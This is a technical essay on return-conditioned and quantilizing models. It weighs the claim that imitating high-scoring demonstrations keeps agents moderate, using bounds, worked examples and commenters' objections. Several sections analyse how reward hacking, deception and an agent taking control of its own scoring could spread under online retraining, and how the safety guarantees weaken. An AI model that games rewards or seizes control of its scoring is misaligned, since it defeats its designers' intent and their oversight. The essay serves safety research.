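In experiments by Frans and colleagues, scores mostly rose with the weight, then sometimes fell. The cleanest comparison changes only the weight, from 1 to 3, on 24 simulated tasks. It uses a goal in place of the positive label, with no value function and no new data. The success rate rose in 17 tasks, fell in 3 and stayed the same in 4. It rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point maze, but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Frans and colleagues suggest that scores fall at high weights because the actions stray too far from the data.

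When Frans and colleagues used labels from a value function, the weight should in theory have made no difference. Their label is positive exactly when the advantage is zero or more, so the probability in the formula is 1 or 0, and raising either to a power doesn't change it. Larger weights still improved performance. This gain must come from the network's imperfect fit or the approximate sampling, neither of which the theorem covers. The researchers also chose the best of several weights between 1 and 3 for each of these tasks. Choosing a weight this way in a real application would require trials.

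Amin and colleagues were more cautious with physical robots. They normally used a weight of 1 because high weights can push actions to the extremes of the recorded range and make the robot move aggressively. They preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label, so that the training examples define how good an action must be.

Guidance can also produce new training data. *ReGuide* (2026) guides a robot's actions with a learned model of how its surroundings respond, then retrains the robot's policy on the resulting episodes. The policy can then learn to take these actions without guidance, provided that they worked when the robot tried them.

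## What the evidence says about moderate and maximizing behaviour

Models that train on their own attempts can improve far beyond the recordings they started with. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) argued that the Online Decision Transformer and similar designs might do so more safely than agents trained directly to maximize a score. He hoped that a model imitating high-scoring behaviour would stay close to what people had shown it, even as its scores rose.

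Marks begins by comparing two ways to make a picture of a cat. The first is to adjust an image until a cat-recognition program rates it as likely as possible to show a cat, which produces a jumble of whiskers and ears. The second is to ask an image generator for a picture captioned "cat", which produces an ordinary cat because the generator samples from the sort of pictures in its training data. In this analogy, a maximizer works like the first method and a Decision Transformer asked for a high score works like the second.

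This approach is appealing for safety because demonstrations contain things the score leaves out. If human demonstrators tidy a room without knocking over a vase, a model of their behaviour is unlikely to knock one over, even if the score ignores vases. Marks expects such a model to be similarly unlikely to hack its reward (earn a score in a way the designer didn't intend), deceive people or resist being switched off. He presents these points as sketches and limits them to tasks where people can demonstrate safe behaviour, even if clumsily, which plausibly include tending a kitchen but may not include managing a power grid.

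An ideal conditioned model never takes an action that no demonstrator would take, which supports the central point. But this holds only for returns the demonstrators sometimes earn, and Marks lists strange inputs among his caveats. He was somewhat reassured that GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 produced normal-looking output from nonsense prompts. The Decision Transformer's flat curves fit that pattern, but RvS's collapse on HalfCheetah does not.

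### Three ways to ask for a high score

Marks distinguishes three ways of requesting a high return. The first is to pick a fixed number, such as 100, and keep it while the agent improves, which he compares to a satisficer. The second is to pick a percentile of the returns so far, such as the 95th, so the target rises with them. Marks calls this a quantilizer and was most excited about it. The third is to sample the target with a bias proportional to the exponential of the reward, as expert-return inference does. He thought this was much closer to an optimizer and was more nervous about its safety.

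Suppose 100 recorded episodes have returns of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. If the requested return is 70, the ideal model repeats the episode that earned 70. A quantilizer that samples from the top 5% repeats one of the five best episodes with equal probability. The exponential rule repeats the best episode 63% of the time and the second best 23% of the time.

If we add one episode with a return of 200, the fixed request for 70 is unaffected. The quantilizer repeats the new episode a fifth of the time, and the exponential rule repeats it almost always.

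A reader asked why Marks wanted a specific percentile instead of a return relative to earlier ones. He replied that he would prefer relative returns but hadn't known how to implement them. Ashley and colleagues' commands are one way to specify relative returns. The "Advantage: positive" label used for Physical Intelligence's robots is a later, related idea.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor's bound for quantilizers says how much harm this kind of selection can add. Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the trusted behaviour produces an episode $\tau$. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction $q$ gives each of those episodes the probability $P(\tau)/q$ and gives every other episode zero. For any cost $C$ that is never negative,

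$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[C] \;=\; \sum_{\tau\,\in\,\text{top } q}\frac{P(\tau)}{q}\,C(\tau)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[C].$$

If demonstrators break a vase in one episode out of 1,000, a quantilizer with $q$ = 5% breaks one in at most 20 out of 1,000. It reaches that limit only if every episode with a broken vase is in the top 5% by score. The bound applies to every kind of harm, so the designer doesn't have to list them. This appeals to anyone who doubts that a score can include everything people care about.

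The guarantee weakens quickly as the target gets rarer. The KL divergence between the quantilizer and the trusted behaviour is $\log(1/q)$, which is about 3.0 nats for the top 5% and about 9.2 nats for a return that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. In the second case, the expected harm could be up to 10,000 times that of the trusted behaviour. If the trusted behaviour breaks vases in one episode out of 1,000, the upper bound on the quantilizer's rate is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

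The limit can therefore become too loose to be useful well before a request exceeds the returns in the data. For a return that the demonstrators never earn, $q$ is zero and the limit is infinite. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound on the shortfall fails at the same point because it divides by return coverage. Neither theorem guarantees that an out-of-range request will work or that the resulting behaviour will be mild.

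### Why the exponential rule matches a KL penalty

A common way to improve an imitator is to train it further by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In an appendix that grew out of a discussion with Ben Edelman, Marks shows that the exponential rule leads to the same policy. Let $\pi_0$ be the imitator and $R(\tau)$ the return of an episode. The exponential rule gives

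$$\pi^*(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\tau \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)} .$$

Taking the logarithm and averaging over the episodes of any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;=\;\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is the objective that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximizes. On the right, $\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and the divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi$ is $\pi^*$. So the exponential rule produces the policy that maximizes this objective.

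A Decision Transformer can sample from this policy without the extra training. The program draws a return with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R}$ and then conditions the model on it. In the Atari version, $\kappa$ is 10 and the scale covers 120 points, so the exponent grows by 1 for every 12 points. It therefore matches reinforcement learning with a penalty of 12 points of return per nat of divergence.

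The exponential tilt isn't always more aggressive than a quantilizer. In the example with four possible returns of 20, 50, 80 and 100, the tilt moved the distribution by about 1.3 nats, less than half the shift of a top-5% request. Marks's nervousness makes more sense for extreme scores, because a top-5% quantilizer can't make any episode more than 20 times as likely, whatever its return, whereas the exponential factor keeps growing with the return.

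The equivalence also holds only in games without chance. When the exponential rule selects a whole episode, it selects the chance outcomes along with the actions. Tomek Korbak, a researcher on AI control at the UK's AI Security Institute, raised this problem in the comments, pointing out that the rule makes an agent act as if the best next state will always occur, however unlikely it is.

In games of chance, conditioning can be much less moderate than the reinforcement learning it is supposed to improve on. In the earlier choice between a sure 60 and a 30% chance of 100, a model following the exponential rule takes the gamble 89% of the time. A model trained by reinforcement learning with the matching penalty takes it only 8% of the time, because that method compares average returns.

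### How far expert-return inference can go

Neither Marks nor Lee and colleagues state a limit on how much expert-return inference can change a single action, but one follows from their formula. At any step, the ideal model multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for an action by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\kappa R/(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}\mid s,a\right]}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\kappa R/(R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}})}\mid s\right]}\;\le\;e^{\kappa}.$$

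The limit holds because every return lies between $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$, so neither average can be more than $e^{\kappa}$ times the other. With $\kappa = 10$, this factor is about 22,000, so an action that recorded players took once in a million such situations could rise to a probability of about 2%.

| Request | Largest possible increase in probability | KL divergence in nats |
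|---|---|---|
| Top half of the returns | 2 times | 0.7 |
| Top 5% | 20 times | 3.0 |
| Highest of 128 sampled returns | 128 times | at most 3.9 |
| A return earned once in 10,000 episodes | 10,000 times | 9.2 |
| Exponential tilt with κ = 10 | about 22,000 times | at most 10 |

At any one step, the rule that requests the highest of 128 sampled returns has a far lower limit than the tilt. It worked about as well in Atari, so the tilt's higher limit doesn't seem to have helped much.

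In a deterministic game whose returns all fit the scale, the factors from successive steps mostly cancel. The average that raises an action's probability at one step becomes the divisor at the next step, apart from the reward already earned. Even an episode of thousands of steps therefore becomes at most 22,000 times as likely, the same limit as for a single action.

This cancellation fails when returns depend on luck. Suppose recorded players bet at one step in 1,000. A bet has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise changes nothing, and a player who never wins a bet gets 0. The tilt makes the ideal model bet about 4% of the time, or 40 times as often as the players. After a losing bet, the next step offers the same choice, and the model is again about 40 times as likely to bet as the players are. Two losing bets in a row are therefore about 1,600 times as common as in the recordings,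 and the factor grows with each further bet.

The cap on the scale can break it too. In Enduro, returns go far above the top token of 100, and the tilt still applies to later points after the model has earned its first 100.

Another commenter raised a related concern about quantilizers, which applies even when luck plays no part. Each action in a plan can be ordinary for a human even if no human would follow the whole plan. Suppose players take a risky shortcut in one room out of ten. A model that takes it in ten rooms in a row does something a player would do once in 10 billion games. Stitching also combines ordinary actions into an unusual plan, but there the result is usually welcome.

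### Can one freak score change everything?

Marks expected novel strategies to spread slowly in a model that trains on its own episodes. Such behaviour would at first be unusual for the model and appear only occasionally, giving people time to intervene. A reader commenting on his post objected that one success might be enough for the model to adopt a new strategy. A rodent that has learned the layout of a maze can go straight to a new food location after finding it once, and a model that has learned how its environment works could do the same. The commenter argued that if every score so far has been around 100 and one hack earns 10,000, the agent's estimate of the possible scores changes completely, so its behaviour should change at once.

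Marks answered with an example of a quantilizer that stores 10,000 episodes and aims for the top 5%. After one hack, 499 of its 500 best episodes still contain no hacking. A network that always hacked when asked for a top return would predict those 499 episodes badly, and training would penalize it. He added that the program calculates the percentile from the stored episodes, so the target doesn't depend on the network's prediction of how high scores might go.

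For an ideal model, Marks is right about the next episode. If the program requests the return of one of the 500 best episodes at random, the model repeats the hack with probability 1/500. But every repeat joins the store and raises the chance of another. If the model retrains continually, the expected number of hacks grows by 0.2% with each new episode and doubles about every 350 episodes. After roughly 3,100 episodes, hacks fill the top 5%, and the model then repeats the hack in every episode.

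This takeover is gradual but could still happen quickly. The Online Decision Transformer's store held up to 1,000 episodes for the robot tasks, so its top 5% would be 50 episodes, and the same takeover would need about 200 new ones. A real network may take longer. On HalfCheetah, the model collected about that many new episodes and its score barely changed.

The commenter is closer to right about the exponential rule, and Marks acknowledged that the outcome there depends on how high the new reward is. With raw scores of 100 for ordinary episodes and 10,000 for the hack, the rule would select the hack almost every time. The Atari rule limits this effect because it fixes the scale in advance. Even so, a single episode at the top of the scale would get 69% of the probability if 9,999 others were at the bottom. A fixed request for 100 avoids this problem because an episode that earned 10,000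 isn't an example of how to earn 100.

The calculation also assumes that the model learns only from what it has done. The commenter doubted this because a model trained on large amounts of text could learn of an exploit from a sentence describing it, and a bigger model might apply knowledge from data that nobody thought was relevant. Either could make a strategy common without the slow accumulation of examples that Marks relies on.

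### Does an exact target reward control?

The same commenter also objected that asking for a precise score might favor taking control of the scoring, even when the score is modest. An agent playing honestly might score above or below the requested return, whereas one that had seized control of the scoring could stop at exactly the right number, or give away any surplus until it reached that number.

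Marks replied that this describes a model that maximizes its chance of earning the requested return, whereas an Online Decision Transformer imitates past episodes that earned it. The distinction is real, but the formula for the ideal model gives the objection some support, because conditioning raises the probability of an action in proportion to how reliably that action led to the requested return.

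Suppose the players in the training data take control of the scoring in one episode out of 1,000, and always hit the requested score when they do. When they play honestly, they hit it 2% of the time. A model that maximized its chance of hitting that score would always take control. The ideal conditioned model would take control in about 4.8% of episodes, 48 times as often as the players did. If honest play hit the score only once in 10,000 episodes, the conditioned model would take control in 91% of episodes.

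The danger is greatest when the requested return is rare. Asking only that the return fall in the top 5% avoids most of it, because by Taylor's bound, taking control can become at most 20 times as common, which here means rising from 0.1% to 2%. If nobody in the recordings ever took control, the ideal model never does either, whatever the target.

The protection fades when the model trains on its own episodes. If each round's episodes replace the previous data and the request stays the same, the share of episodes in which the model takes control rises from 0.1% to 4.8%, then 71%, then 99%. After three rounds, imitating the successful episodes is almost the same as maximizing the chance of success.

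### How retraining wears down the guarantee

Marks's favorite version has a similar problem, because its percentile is relative to the latest data. Selecting the top 5% can make an episode 20 times as likely in one round. If the model's own episodes replace the training data and the top 5% are selected again, the factor can reach 400 relative to the human demonstrations, and 8,000 after a third round. Those three rounds allow a shift of 9.0 nats, about as much as asking the original model for a return seen once in 8,000 episodes would.

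That still understates the possible change, because the model's mistakes and random variation can produce actions that no demonstrator would take. A bound that multiplies the demonstrators' probabilities does not cover actions whose probability was zero. Marks describes a trade-off in which a poorer model of the demonstrations explores more and may improve faster, but gives less assurance that its behaviour will stay familiar. Korbak comments that the novelty depends on the real environment, since a model trained only on episodes and rewards it generated itself should not change on average.

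Marks anticipated that broken vases and deception could start to look normal to a model after enough online training. He suggested, among other things, keeping the original human episodes as a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half. In a quantilizer with $q$ = 5%, a high-scoring hack becomes 20 times as common each round if the model trains only on its latest episodes, and 10 times as common if half the data comes from humans. Humans would have to supply at least 95% of the data to stop the growth.

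Good new strategies spread in the same way as hacks, so a share large enough to hold back a hack would also hold back improvement. The percentile rule can't distinguish the two because it uses only the score. Marks's other suggestion is to use human feedback to lower the score of a bad strategy when it first appears. This could separate hacks from improvements if people notice the bad strategy in time.

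### Checking the three readings against the experiments

Requesting a fixed score should produce a satisficer only if the model gets low scores when asked for them. Srivastava and colleagues' moon-landing agents mostly did. But the Decision Transformer that Tanaka and colleagues tested on Ant exceeded every requested score, and the scores of Zheng and colleagues' Hopper model largely stopped depending on the request after online training.

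A designer who wanted a modest agent could have been misled by either the Ant or the Hopper model. Requesting a lower score sometimes fails to restrain a model, so someone has to test whether it works on each one, ideally after each round of training. Tanaka and colleagues' network corrects much of this fault, at least for requests within the range of the data.

In Zheng and colleagues' Hopper test, percentile targets did worse than a fixed target of twice an expert's return, although part of the difference may have come from how much data each run gathered.

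Few of these experiments measure harm separately from the score. Pei and colleagues did so with simulated patients, and the more moderate request led to less harm. But both requests were for scores within the range of the training data, so the result doesn't show how harm changes when a user asks for a higher score than any in the data.

The methods that most clearly scored above their training data also weaken the argument from imitation. When the requested score is high enough, the ideal version of Q-Align DT picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it is a maximizer, though of an estimate rather than the true return. The rest of its training, including the loss for imitating recorded actions, keeps the trained model near the data.

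The plain return-conditioned model behaves moderately, in that it mostly stays near its training data and gains little from requests for extreme scores. Adding a value function raises scores by making the model somewhat less moderate.

### What a plateau might mean

The argument for moderation looks most convincing when a plot shows the model's scores levelling off. The user asks for a score far above any in the training data, and the model keeps playing at a level seen in that data, which can look like restraint.

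Satisficing alone can't explain a plateau below the diagonal, where the agent scores less than the user requested. If an agent aims for a score that is good enough, and the user has set that score at 100, it has no reason to settle for 42. It should keep trying until it reaches 100, and then stop.

Restraint that comes from imitation fits the evidence better. A model that stays close to its recorded behaviour should level off at about the standard of the better recordings, and the Decision Transformer does perform about as well as imitation of the top tenth. But any restraint would then come from the recordings, so if the best recorded players won by exploiting a fault in the game, asking for a high score would lead the model to exploit it too.

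Another explanation is that the model may not have learned which actions would earn more, or that the difference between a high request and an absurd one may not reach it, as probably happens in Chen and colleagues' Atari code. The best evidence for this explanation comes from HalfCheetah medium, where the Decision Transformer and Tanaka and colleagues' network both peaked at about 43, while Q-Align DT reached 65.3 with the same recordings and simulator. The recordings therefore held enough information to run faster, but the two plainer models didn't extract it.

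Sometimes scores plateau because the model can't score any higher. In Key-to-Door, the environment sets the limit, since a success already earns the maximum. The network can also limit the score. Lee and colleagues' smaller network scored well below their larger one with the same recordings and request rule. Nothing in that rule called for lower scores, so the smaller network's result wasn't a case of moderate behaviour.

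These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model scores moderately because it doesn't know how to do better, new data or a value function should raise its score, and if the network is the limit, a bigger network should. None of these changes should raise a satisficer's score, because an agent content with 42 would stay at 42 even after learning how to earn 65. The Online Decision Transformer's average score on Hopper rose sharply after it gathered new data, which is hard to reconcile with satisficing, although changed settings contributed to the rise.

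Ignorance or limited ability is therefore the better explanation for most of the plateaus in these studies, and some of the rest occur because imitators stay close to their training data. A designer shouldn't count on a plateau lasting, because the model may leave it once someone gives it better data.

### Tests that would look at behaviour

A total score doesn't show whether a model is behaving as its demonstrators would. An episode that earns 500 legitimately and one that earns 500 through a bug are the same point on a plot of requested against achieved return.

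Marks proposed experiments that would tell them apart. One would directly test the disagreement about freak scores, using small grid worlds in which demonstrators do the task properly but an undesirable shortcut exists. In a tomato-watering task, for example, the agent can get reward by putting a bucket on its head. The experimenter would first check that the offline model behaves well, then let it gather new data and record when the shortcut appears and whether it becomes dominant quickly or in irregular bursts.

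He also suggested Qbert, which has a known trick for unlimited points, and text summaries written to score well on a frozen reward model. In earlier work, strong optimization against such a model had produced summaries that people didn't like. Marks wanted to know whether a quantilizer would overfit more slowly. He expected the exponential rule to overfit much as KL-penalized training does, given that the two are equivalent. Another reader proposed planting extra exploits in NetHack, a complicated dungeon game that current programs were far from mastering, to see whether the model would find them.

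The summary experiment is the closest to how people use language models. A designer can train a model on texts preceded by their human ratings, then ask it for a text with a high rating. If good human writers regularly earn that rating, the model is unlikely to produce strange texts that flatter raters better than anything a person would write. Raising the requested rating brings such texts back, and it makes little difference whether they come from conditioning or reinforcement learning.

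Companies train today's leading AI agents largely by reinforcement learning on task rewards, so the curves for Hopper and Seaquest are only indirect evidence about them. The most useful connection is the KL equivalence, which shows that a penalty for leaving human-like behaviour can have the same effect as conditioning, but also that a weak penalty allows a large shift away from that behaviour. Physical Intelligence's robots are a more direct case because they act on a request, though a value function determines which actions count as good, and that standard can rise as the robots improve.
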